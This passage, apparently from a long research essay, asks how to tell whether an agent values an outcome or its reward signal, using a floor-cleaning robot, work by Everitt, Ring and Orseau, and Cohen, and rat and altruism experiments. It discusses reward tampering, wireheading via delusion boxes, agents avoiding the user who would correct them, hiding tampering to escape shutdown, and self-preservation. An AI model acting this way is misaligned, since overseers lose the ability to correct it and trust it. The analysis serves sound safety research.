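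For the robot, the square is the choice between sweeping and staying on its charger. The floor, photograph, score, stored number and change to the program are circles in a row. The candidate goals differ only in where the arrow to the diamond starts, which is the floor if the robot wants a clean floor and the score if it wants a high score.

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to rule out instrumental goals, which an agent has only as a means to something else. An agent can want to influence a thing as a means only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a diamond. The floor and the photograph both lie on such a path in the score-seeking robot's diagram, but the photograph does not in the clean-floor robot's diagram. If the robot can reach the camera, the diagram also needs an arrow directly from the decision to the photograph. The score-seeking robot then has a path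 to its diamond that avoids the floor, so it may want to cover the lens. The diagram does not establish that it will, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

### When an agent intends an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of diagram to define intention. In its simplest form, the definition is that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed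 anyway.

The formal version compares expected utilities. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if, for some π′,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed as it would be under π,

and no smaller set would do. The size limit excludes side effects. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and no one of these would be enough, she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because leaving it out of *Y* makes no difference. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in particular circumstances. A recommendation program may intend a user to keep watching, but not on the occasions when the user has fallen asleep with the app running.

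For the robot that wants only a high score, suppose a high score is worth 1 and sweeping subtracts 0.2. Sweeping is then worth 0.8 overall, and staying on the charger is worth 0.

1. Guarantee the high score. Staying put is now worth 1, which is more than 0.8, so the robot intends the high score.
2. Guarantee the high stored number but not the score. Staying put is still worth 0, so the robot does not intend the stored number.
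3. Guarantee the clean floor, perhaps by hiring a cleaner. The camera photographs the clean floor and the program gives it a high score, so staying put is worth 1. The robot therefore intends the clean floor.

Another robot wants only a clean floor. With the same numbers, staying put is worth 1 to this robot if a clean floor is guaranteed, but 0 if a high score is guaranteed. The robot therefore intends a clean floor but not a high score.

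Both robots therefore intend a clean floor, although one wants it only for the score. Ward and colleagues deliberately defined intention to include means as well as ends. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to acquire the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. Asking only whether an agent intends the outcome therefore doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from an agent that cares about the outcome itself.

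Testing every item in the chain helps when the robot has a single goal. It then intends everything up to that goal and nothing after it, so the last intended item is the goal. This method fails for a robot that values a clean floor and a high score at 0.5 each. Sweeping is again worth 0.8. Guaranteeing the clean floor also brings the high score, so staying put becomes worth 1, which is more than sweeping. Guaranteeing only the score makes staying put worth 0.5. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains the clean floor but not the score, and the definition implies that the robot does not intend a high score, even though the score is half of what it values.

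### Intention without known utilities

These calculations assume we already know what the robot wants. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which we check whether the agent changes its policy when somebody guarantees the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every intervention and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

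They apply the behavioural version to agents that other researchers trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of one agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. An observer who compared only the coin with the reward would have missed the first agent's most likely goal, which was to reach the end of the level.

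Guaranteeing an outcome may also change other things that affect behaviour. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have shown GPT-4 what the instructions were for. Or it may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

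### Separating ends from means

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds the intervention missing from the definition of intention. To test whether an agent values something for its own sake, the researchers stop it from affecting anything else, then change how it comes about and check whether the agent still adapts.

In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, going left gives it the same 70% chance, and a mouse that knows this will switch. But if its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that its position mattered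 to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

To test for the clean floor, the observer similarly tapes a picture over the lens, so that the floor no longer affects the photograph, and then replaces the robot's detergent with one that leaves the floor sticky, so that only sweeping will clean it. A robot that values a clean floor for its own sake will switch from mopping to sweeping. A score-seeking robot has no reason to switch. A robot that mops out of habit will keep mopping, so the observer won't mistake its habit for an interest in the floor.

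An experimenter can check whether a robot values the score for its own sake by disconnecting the score from the stored number and changing the scoring program to give marks for shine instead of cleanliness. If the robot does value the score this way, it will start polishing. The robot with two goals adapts in both checks, so this procedure detects the interest in reward that the definition of intention missed.

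The agent has to know about the changes, and Kenton and colleagues let it learn about them through repeated trials. Such trials could also change what the agent wants, as with the month of sweeping under an unplugged camera, so it is safer to inform the agent another way.

Even this procedure depends on which variables are listed. Kenton and colleagues note that if the diagram omits what an agent values, their method will label the immediate causes of that thing as the agent's goals. If the robot wants to please its owner and the diagram leaves the owner out, the robot will appear to value the clean floor for its own sake. Once the diagram includes the owner, the observer can prevent the owner from ever seeing the floor and check whether the robot still adapts.

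They also advise including only things that somebody knows how to measure and change. This excludes some natural descriptions of a goal. "Doing well at the task" may accurately describe a language model's goal, but the observer can't test it against the grader's approval without first deciding what would count as doing well when the grader disapproves.

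## Breaking the link between outcome and reward

Suppose the observer thinks the robot's goal is either a clean floor or a high score. To tell which, the observer needs a situation in which the robot can get one without the other, and the result depends on how much the robot knows about that situation. The observer can change the world without the robot's knowledge, change only the robot's beliefs, or change both by offering the robot an informed choice.

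### Three interventions on the robot

Suppose the robot can find dirt only by looking at pictures from the ceiling camera, and somebody tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. A robot that wants only a clean floor will then stay on its charger, because it sees no dirt and thinks the floor is clean. An observer might wrongly conclude that it had been cleaning for the score, since it stopped as soon as the score came without any cleaning. The verdicts given earlier for each pattern of behaviour assume that the agent has noticed the break between outcome and reward, and this robot hasn't.

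*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes a person making the same kind of error. Somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair, but nobody would infer that he wanted to be shot.

An observer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a robot cares about the floor when it wants only a high score. If somebody secretly disconnects the scoring program but leaves the camera alone, such a robot keeps sweeping because it still expects a score.

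A secret change becomes informative once the robot discovers it. If the brush picks up crumbs from a floor that looks spotless in the photograph, the robot may work out that something is covering the lens. A robot that wants a clean floor will then sweep everywhere or take the photograph down so that it can see, while one that wants a high score will leave the photograph in place.

Alternatively, the observer can leave the camera and the program unchanged and convince the robot that every photograph now gets full marks. If the robot believes this, it has no reason to sweep for the score. A false belief works as well as a true one because the test concerns what the agent expects. This is useful when nobody can break the real link. With a language model, developers can try to change the belief by finetuning.

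Changing one belief may change others. A robot that hears that its scores no longer depend on the floor might infer that its owner has moved out, and stop sweeping because it had been sweeping to please the owner. As a comparison, the observer could tell a second, identical robot that the scores have changed in a way that leaves the link intact, for example that full marks are now 10 instead of 100. If both robots stop sweeping, the broken link is probably not the reason.

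The observer gives the robot a photograph of a clean floor and explains two options so that it can make an informed choice. If the robot sweeps, the scoring program will stay off, so the floor will be clean but there will be no score. If it tapes the photograph over the lens, the program will run, so the score will be high but the floor will stay dirty.

| What the observer does | Robot that wants a clean floor | Robot that wants a high score |
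|---|---|---|
| Secretly covers the lens | Stays on its charger | Stays on its charger |
| Secretly disconnects the scoring program | Sweeps | Sweeps |
| Convinces the robot that every photograph gets full marks | Sweeps | Stays on its charger |
| Offers an informed choice between sweeping and covering the lens | Sweeps | Covers the lens |

Neither secret change distinguishes the two robots. The informed choice distinguishes them most clearly because each robot acts, so an observer doesn't have to interpret a robot that stays on its charger.

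A direct choice can hide a weaker interest in the score, like that of the robot with weights (0.6, 0.4), so the observer should also offer each option by itself.

### The nearest-cause objection

The robot that stops sweeping because of a hidden photograph has a counterpart in the debate over Fodor's theory. A dog causes the dog symbol only by way of an image on the retina. Why, then, does the symbol mean "dog" and not "image of a dog"? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with an unrealistically simple case in which every dog reaches the symbol through one kind of image, and applies Fodor's three conditions to the image:

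1. It is a law that the image causes the symbol.
2. If the image stopped causing the symbol, dogs would stop causing it too, because they have no other route. But dogs could stop causing the symbol while the image still did. Dogs would only have to start looking different.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment and has nothing to do with how the connections arose.

The image therefore meets the conditions, and the symbol means "image of a dog". Fodor designed the conditions to exclude foxes, but here they also exclude dogs.

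The same steps work for goals. A dirty floor makes the robot sweep only by causing it to estimate that the floor is dirty. If that estimate stopped making the robot sweep, dirty floors would stop making it sweep too. But if dirty floors stopped producing the estimate, as they do when a photograph covers the lens, the estimate would still make the robot sweep whenever something else produced it. So the robot's goal appears to concern its estimate of the floor.

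The argument about the robot applies to any agent. A nurse acts on her estimate of how her patients are doing, and if false readings convinced her that they were all well, she would go home. Every agent acts on its own estimates, so by this reasoning no agent has a goal about anything except its estimates. That can't be right, or at least it leaves no difference between a nurse who wants her patients to recover and one who only wants to believe that they have.

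Fodor replied that the connection between dogs and the symbol doesn't depend on any single image. A dog can cause the symbol by how it looks from the front, how it looks from behind or how it barks. If one of these stopped causing the symbol, dogs would still cause it through the others. Similarly, a robot with better equipment could detect dirt through a camera, a sensor in its brush and the drag on its wheels. It would still sweep if any one of these methods failed.

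The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rejoinder that nothing now meets Fodor's conditions, which require one connection on which all the others depend. The dog connection doesn't qualify, because it could vanish while every image kept its power to cause the symbol. No image's connection qualifies either, because the dog connection and those from the other images and sounds could survive its loss. Since the conditions are only meant to be sufficient, this doesn't prove that the symbol is meaningless, but a theory that assigns no meaning to any symbol with several sensory routes is not much use.

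Someone might also combine all the images, barks and smells into one long disjunction. The connection between dogs and the symbol does depend on that disjunction, so the symbol would mean "this image or that image or this bark, and so on". Fodor's defender can answer that the list has no end, because people keep finding new ways to detect dogs, such as a paw print or a DNA test, and that it's doubtful any law covers such a list. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both of Fodor's reasons for denying that symbols mean sensory stimulation, and the dispute has no agreed resolution.

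Fodor's reply is weaker for the robot because reward often reaches an agent through one channel. The robot's score arrives as a single number in one file, so the same steps that turned "dog" into "image of a dog" lead us to interpret a robot that wants a high score as wanting a high stored number. The reply also doesn't help if the robot sees the floor only through the ceiling camera, because all its information about the floor comes through the camera's picture. Its designers could add a second camera, or a person who walks across the floor in white socks to check it. The robot would then have more than one source of information about the floor, and the reply would have some force, but so would the rejoinder.

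### Whether an informed choice meets the objection

When applied to goals, the nearest-cause objection relies on cases in which the agent is deceived. If a photograph the robot doesn't know about stops its estimate from tracking the floor, the robot acts on the estimate, as any agent would. A robot that knows about the photograph can instead compare a future in which the floor is clean with one in which it only believes the floor is clean.

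Suppose the robot is about to shut down for the night, and the observer offers it two arrangements that cost the same:

- A cleaner will clean the floor, but the robot will wake up with a false memory of having seen a dirty floor.
- Nobody will clean the floor, but the robot will wake up with a false memory of having seen a clean one.

A robot that wants a clean floor chooses the cleaner, while a robot that wants to believe that the floor is clean chooses the pleasant false memory. Both use their present estimates to predict what each arrangement will bring, and their predictions are the same, but they prefer different results. So although every agent acts *on* its estimates, it doesn't follow that every agent acts *for the sake of* them.

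People make choices like this when they buy life insurance. The buyer pays for an outcome he will never observe, so he can't be paying for a future belief that his family is provided for.

A critic could reply that the buyer pays for peace of mind now, and that the robot, too, may only want to be able to predict a clean floor. The observer can test this by offering, before the robot chooses, to alter its forecasting so that every plan will seem to end in a clean floor. The robot should accept if it only wants to predict a clean floor. If it wants the floor to be clean, it should refuse, because it can still predict that, with altered forecasts, it would choose badly and leave the floor dirty.

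The forecast the robot has at the moment of choosing cannot be its goal, because no choice can change that forecast and so no choice could count as pursuing it. If the critic now says that the robot wants only this forecast, the critic is describing how an agent uses a forecast rather than a goal.

An informed choice therefore answers the objection as it applies to goals, but only if we already grant that the robot can think of a clean floor separately from a false memory of one. Fodor couldn't have used this answer, because he was trying to explain how anything could have such thoughts.

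### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask which agents would choose the photograph if they could put up any photograph they liked. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that can replace the agent's observations. At each step, the agent acts on the world and writes a short program *d* for the box. If the world outputs the observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). At the start *d*(*o*) = *o*, so the box changes nothing.

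Ring and Orseau consider four idealised planners modelled on AIXI, the theoretical reward maximiser. These agents have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists, so their choice is informed. Ring and Orseau argue that three of the four would use it.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It will do so at the latest when it is confident enough that the box is real. Let *P* be its credence that there is a box and *r* the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than *P*. Not using it is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The first amount exceeds the second when

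*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

The agent is certain to use the box once its credence passes two thirds if the honest average is 0.5, or about 0.91 if the honest average is 0.9, since there is then less to gain.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If honest sweeping takes 10 steps and faked observations would also satisfy the goal in 3, finishing 7 steps sooner is worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much. The agent therefore uses the box whenever it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 128 chance of achieving the goal.

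The *prediction-seeking agent* wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce something monotonous. The *knowledge-seeking agent* wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It won't use the box consistently, because the box can only show it the output of a program the agent wrote, which teaches it nothing about the outside world.

Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's utility as a function of its observations alone. A robot built this way wants a sequence of pictures in which the floor becomes clean, and the box supplies those pictures. Their result for this agent therefore doesn't show that an agent with a goal about the world would settle for a photograph. They conclude that all the agents except the knowledge-seeker care only about "some inner value", but for the goal-seeker this follows from how they define its utility. They don't consider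 an agent whose utility depends on the floor itself, which is the agent that the test is supposed to identify.

The box also shows how an informed choice can mislead us about an agent's goal. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace the reward in each observation, but the goal-seeking agent generally has to replace everything it sees, which leaves it blind to its surroundings. That blindness becomes dangerous when Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agents' programs, so that an agent can in effect die. The goal-seeking agent may then look for a safe place before it uses the box, or may pursue the goal without the box. Similarly, a robot that sees only through the ceiling camera might refuse the photograph because it doesn't want to fall down the stairs, in which case its refusal wouldn't show that it cares about the floor.

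Continued activity can also mislead. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program. It already gets as much reward as it can, so it protects its ability to keep getting it. A score-seeking robot with a photograph over its lens might therefore keep clearing away anything that could block the path to its charger, and an observer might mistake this for tidying.

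### Judging the future by the present reward function

The agent missing from Ring and Orseau's list needs some way of valuing future states other than by the reward that will arrive in them. Everitt and colleagues analyse one, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary reward maximiser adds up the rewards that it expects to receive:

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ),

where *S*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The alternative agent, choosing at time *k*, adds up

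Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ).

It judges every future state by the reward function that it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*.

Suppose the observer offers to rewrite the robot's scoring program so that every floor gets full marks. The ordinary maximiser values a dirty floor tomorrow at full marks, because tomorrow's program will award them. The alternative agent values tomorrow's floor using today's program, which gives a dirty floor very few marks, so it has no reason to accept the offer.

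Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of squares in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives a point for each rock and takes one away for each diamond. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also reach two squares that flip the settings for rocks and diamonds.

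- An ordinary reward maximiser makes both settings positive and collects everything.
- An agent that judges by its present function, and foresees that a corrected function would change its later actions, leaves the settings alone but avoids the user.
- An agent that judges by its present function, and plans as if it would always act on that function, leaves the settings alone and doesn't avoid the user.

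The agent that avoids the user would pass a test for reward tampering, since it turns down easy reward. But it pursues rocks and keeps away from the one person who could correct it. Refusing to rewrite the reward function is evidence that an agent doesn't simply want reward, but not that it wants what its designer wanted.

Tampering is ambiguous as well. The results for agents that judge by their present function assume that the function has no direct effect on the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that if other people or agents can inspect the function, an agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For example, a robot might rewrite its scoring program in order to get the floor clean, because its owner will lend the good mop only to robots with a certain program.

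An agent that judges future outcomes by its present reward function can still have a reason to tape a photograph over its lens. If the function scores pictures, a picture of a clean floor gets full marks. The agent then acts like the robot that wants a clean-looking photograph, but an observer who tested it only by offering to rewrite the function might wrongly conclude that it wanted a clean floor.

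Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs. To plan, an agent needs a summary of its past observations and actions from which it can predict what it will observe next. The reward function can score this summary instead of the latest camera image. Suppose the agent has seen where the diamonds are and then adds fake ones to its camera image. To predict what it would see if it later removed the fakes, it has to keep track of the real diamonds. The fakes don't change its beliefs about the real diamonds, so they earn no reward.

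This resembles the agent that wants a clean floor, choosing between the cleaner and the false memory. That agent consults its beliefs about the floor, but it has no reason to falsify them as long as it judges future states by its current model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this kind of design the natural way to avoid the problem. The pistol and the hair dryer come from the paper's discussion of the design's drawback, which is that the agent depends on an accurate model.

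This remedy requires the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find beliefs that the function misreads as success. The agent must also have observations that sometimes reveal how the task is going. A robot whose lens has always been covered by the photograph has no reason to represent the actual floor, so nobody could explain the difference to it and it could not make an informed choice.

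### When the agent does not know what its reward tracks

So far the robot has had a definite goal, and only the observer has been unsure what it is. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that is itself unsure of its goal and treats its observations, including its rewards, as information about what that goal is. They argue that such an agent can never determine whether its goal concerns the reward itself or what the reward is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

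Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the *distal model*, reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal model*, reward equals the number in the camera's image. The two numbers have always been the same, so the past rewards fit both models equally well.

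Cohen takes the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content, which the image on the retina raises for Fodor. Here, though, the agent can investigate the problem by breaking the link between outcome and reward on its own. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera and finds that its reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent now has a reason to control what the camera records and, if it plans far enough ahead, to stop anybody from interfering.

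The conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Cohen states openly:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start.
4. Experiments are cheap relative to what it could gain from them.
5. Its available actions are rich enough for it to gain control over its reward.
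6. It can outwit people who try to prevent this.

Only the first four concern whether the agent comes to favour the signal over the distant state, and they don't always hold. Cohen himself expects the third to fail for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model that includes the Earth, a computer and someone who might alter the result. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would use up too much of the time that matters to it.

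The argument also assumes that the agent treats reward as evidence about its goal, which Turner denies for many trained agents. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. It can't know in advance what each game requires, so to do well it has to treat the score, or something like it, as information about what to aim for. This is persuasive for agents that must learn new tasks, but less so for a robot that has cleaned the same floor for years and may have come to want it clean.

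In the same interview, Cohen says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" amount to the same thing if the agent is convinced. That is true as long as nothing changes the agent's mind. But suppose somebody proves to the agent that from now on the loser gets the reward. If it wanted reward and had believed that reward came from winning, it should start losing on purpose, whereas if it just wanted to win, it should keep trying to win. The agent's choice after learning of the change can therefore distinguish the two descriptions.

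An agent of Cohen's kind may change its behaviour during the test. Suppose the robot starts with a credence of 0.7 that its reward tracks the floor itself and 0.3 that its reward tracks the picture. It can either sweep or cover the lens, and it sweeps. It receives no score, so its credence that its reward tracks the floor collapses, and the next day it covers the lens. The robot was seeking reward on both days and changed only its belief about how to get it, so its first choice wrongly suggested that its goal was a clean floor.

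Byrnes's robot shows the same sequence of behaviour, but because its desire for a clean floor fades over a month of unrewarded sweeping. The observer can distinguish the two robots by telling them in advance which option will bring the score. Cohen's robot then covers the lens on the first day, because it has learned from the explanation what it would otherwise have learned from the experiment. Byrnes's robot still sweeps at first, because hearing about the score doesn't change its desires. It stops only after the missing scores have weakened its desire for a clean floor.

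The interviewers ask Cohen whether designers could solve the problem by putting paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. He replies that the proximal model would still work with a small amendment, that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Each amendment would make the model more complicated, and he thinks enough of them might lead an agent to disregard it, but he considers this a question for research. An observer faces the same limit, because a robot that turns down one photograph may want a clean floor or may want a high score from a camera that nobody has covered with a photograph. The observer could tell these apart only by using a different kind of break, such as a change to the scoring program.

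### A checklist for breaking the link

The agent has to know the following before its choice counts as evidence:

- It knows which option still leads to the outcome and which still leads to the reward.
- It believes that the offer is real and that it can carry out either option.
- It expects no punishment for choosing the reward. Cohen argues that a far-sighted reward-seeker would avoid any small act of tampering that people would notice, because they would shut it down. Such an agent turns down the photograph for the sake of its future scores.

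Other things have to stay as they were:

- The agent's desires do not change between the offer and the choice.
- Both options cost about the same and are equally safe. If covering the lens would blind the robot, it needs a second camera of its own.
- The rest of the chain stays intact. A high score from the photograph must still lead to a high stored number, or a robot that wants the number will refuse the photograph too.

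Three observations would show that the break succeeded:

- The agent predicts the results correctly. Asked what will happen if it covers the lens, it forecasts a dirty floor and a high score, and for sweeping it forecasts the reverse.
- Agents with known goals behave as they should. If a robot programmed to maximise its score also sweeps, something is wrong with the offer.
- The old behaviour returns when the observer restores the link and tells the agent. If it doesn't, the intervention has probably changed what the agent wants as well as what it believes.

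## Changing one disposition and watching the other

Covering the lens separates the clean floor from the high score, but the robot keeps whatever interest it had in each. The test's conditions concern a change in what the robot pursues. Under condition 2, the robot would stop pursuing high scores if it stopped pursuing clean floors. An observer who breaks the link between floor and score sees that it connected the two pursuits, but has to infer which pursuit depended on the other from what the robot gives up. A more direct test is to remove the robot's interest in clean floors, leave the camera and the scoring program alone, and see whether it still pursues the score.

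In the two-weight model this means setting *a* or *b* to 0, which always gives the same result as breaking the link. With a real agent, this method avoids making the agent's surroundings look odd, since it needs no photograph over the lens and no offer that the robot might disbelieve. But nobody can simply turn down a single desire, and a change meant for one may affect others or damage something that isn't a desire at all. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades in rats and, less directly, in people.

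### Making a rat dislike its food

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then fed the rats pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. A second group ate pellets and received injections at separate times, so they had no reason to associate the illness with the food. Both groups could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The first group pressed it less than the second.

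This procedure, outcome devaluation, depends on the lever delivering nothing during the test. If pressing still produced pellets, the rats could learn during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, and the experiment would show only that punishment works. Without pellets, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Abel and Ho call this ability to combine a goal with new knowledge perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior.

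In terms of the test, Adams and Dickinson removed the rats' pursuit of pellets and found that lever-pressing then declined. The pursuit of pellets doesn't depend on lever-pressing in the same way, since a hungry rat will eat pellets whether or not there is a lever in the cage.

A rat might also press less because it has become sluggish or lost its appetite for everything. Later experimenters controlled for this by training rats on two levers, one for food pellets and one for a sucrose solution, and letting them have their fill of one food before the test. Healthy rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just had, but not on the other. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, pressed less on both, a difference that a single lever would not have shown.

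Experimenters can also increase the value of an outcome. In one set of experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses, each of which produced a drink with one of two flavors that mattered little to them. The rats made the responses for a flavor less often than the others after the experimenters paired that flavor with illness, and more often after they paired it with sugar.

Changing what an animal needs may not change its behavior until the animal has learned how the change affects what a reward is worth to it. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were full, then tested them while they were hungry, without delivering any food. Hunger had no detectable effect on how often they pressed unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. So if an experimenter changes a need and the behavior stays the same, the behavior may still depend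 on that need.

### What devaluation shows about reward

The pellet counts as the outcome in these experiments, and eating it normally comes with something like a reward, such as a pleasant taste or a signal in the rat's brain. Illness devalues both at once. A rat that wanted pellets would stop pressing, but so would a rat that wanted only the pleasure of eating them, because pellets no longer provide it. Devaluation therefore shows that the rat was pressing for something to do with pellets, but not whether that was the food or the pleasure.

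The names for the procedure reflect this. Many psychologists call it outcome devaluation, López, Soto and Bura (2016) call it devaluing the reinforcer, and Abel and Ho call it reward devaluation. The difference doesn't matter for the question these experiments were meant to answer, which is whether the rat presses the lever for the sake of what it brings. To find out whether the rat's goal is food or pleasure, an experimenter would have to remove its interest in one and leave its interest in the other intact.

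### When the rat keeps pressing

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 food-rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After devaluation, the first group pressed less, but the second group kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted.

Psychologists usually conclude that pressing had become a habit for these rats, meaning that the sight of the lever now triggers pressing directly, whatever pressing leads to. But the rats also look like the robot that still polishes after losing its interest in clean floors, so one might instead conclude that they had a second goal all along.

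There are good reasons to prefer the habit explanation. Pressing produces no food during the test, so a second goal would have to concern the pressing itself or something that still comes with it, such as a click. If the rats had always had such a goal, those with less training should have kept pressing too. Devaluation also tends to reduce pressing more after training on a random ratio schedule than on a random interval schedule. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food, so a rat that presses faster eats more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available at unpredictable times and the next press collects it, so extra presses gain the rat very little. The difference makes sense if habits form more easily when rats have little experience of getting more food by pressing more.

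The effect of long training is less certain. López and colleagues cite Adams's result alongside a contrary one from Colwill and Triola (2002), whose rats still responded to devaluation after extended training. An observer can't assume that an agent acts from habit just because it has practiced a lot.

A better way to tell a habit from a second goal is to offer an unfamiliar means to the suspected goal. A rat that likes the click might learn to pull a chain that makes the same click, but a rat that presses the lever only from habit has no reason to pull the chain. Suppose the robot still polishes after someone removes its interest in clean floors. The observer can install a lamp that makes floors look shiny in photographs and tell the robot what it does. If the robot turns on the lamp, it probably wants the score, but if it ignores the lamp and keeps polishing, it is probably acting from habit.

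A rat may also keep pressing because the devaluation failed and it still likes the food. Experimenters therefore check afterwards whether the rat will eat it. In one study, rats had received amphetamine, which speeds up the formation of habits, and some also received eticlopride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors. The rats given both drugs kept pressing when the lever delivered nothing, and later when it delivered the food that had made them ill. Since they avoided that food in the eating test, a failed devaluation could not explain their behavior.

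### Helping a stranger when it is easy to leave

People who help someone in distress often feel better afterwards. They may want the other person's suffering to end, or they may want relief from their own discomfort at seeing it. This is the same problem as the robot's if we count the victim's relief as the outcome and the helper's relief as the reward.

*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) states the two positions in terms of ultimate goals. Psychologists had long assumed that people help others with the ultimate goal of benefiting themselves. Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathy for a person produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person.

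Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1981 with 44 female students. Each watched what she believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks during a memory task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was an actress. She was visibly distressed and said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her especially sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

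The experiment varied two things. Some participants had read a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests seem much like their own, which was meant to increase their empathy, while for others she seemed very different. Some participants knew that if they didn't help, they could leave after watching two rounds of shocks, while others knew they would have to watch all ten. The table gives the percentage who offered to trade places.

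| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Let *a* be the weight a participant puts on Elaine's relief and *b* the weight she puts on her own. If leaving is hard, helping achieves both, so it is worth *a* + *b*. If leaving is easy, she can get her own relief by walking out, so helping adds only *a*. If empathy increases only *b*, because Elaine's suffering is more painful to watch, an easy exit should make the more empathic participants much less willing to help, as it did the others. If empathy increases *a*, they should help even when they could leave. The results fit the second prediction. With 11 people in each group, the difference between 91% and 82% is one person.

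The experiment changes a disposition by increasing empathy, and it uses an easy exit to break the link between Elaine's relief and the participants' own. It supports the analogue of condition 3, because the more empathic participants still pursued Elaine's relief when they didn't need it for their own. It doesn't test condition 2, because nobody removed the participants' concern for Elaine to see whether they would also stop pursuing their own relief.

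The questionnaire might have changed something besides empathy, so a second experiment manipulated how participants understood their own feelings. They took a harmless pill and were told it had a side effect. Some were told it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they could attribute their sympathy to the pill and would see their distress as their response to Elaine. Others were told it would make them uneasy, which left sympathy as their response. When leaving was easy, 33% of the distressed group and 83% of the sympathetic group helped. When leaving was hard, 75% of the distressed group and 58% of the sympathetic group did. The 58% is lower than the hypothesis would suggest, although each percentage is based on only 12 people.

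According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, more than half a dozen experiments have used this logic, and they consistently find that people with little empathy help less when escape is easy. The pattern is good evidence against the theory that empathic people help only to get away from an upsetting sight. But there are other things that they might want for themselves, and defenders of self-interest have proposed several:

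- **Freedom from the memory.** Leaving the room doesn't stop a person from thinking about the victim. In two later experiments, researchers therefore varied whether participants expected to be able to put the victim out of their minds. Empathic participants still tended to help when they expected to do so.
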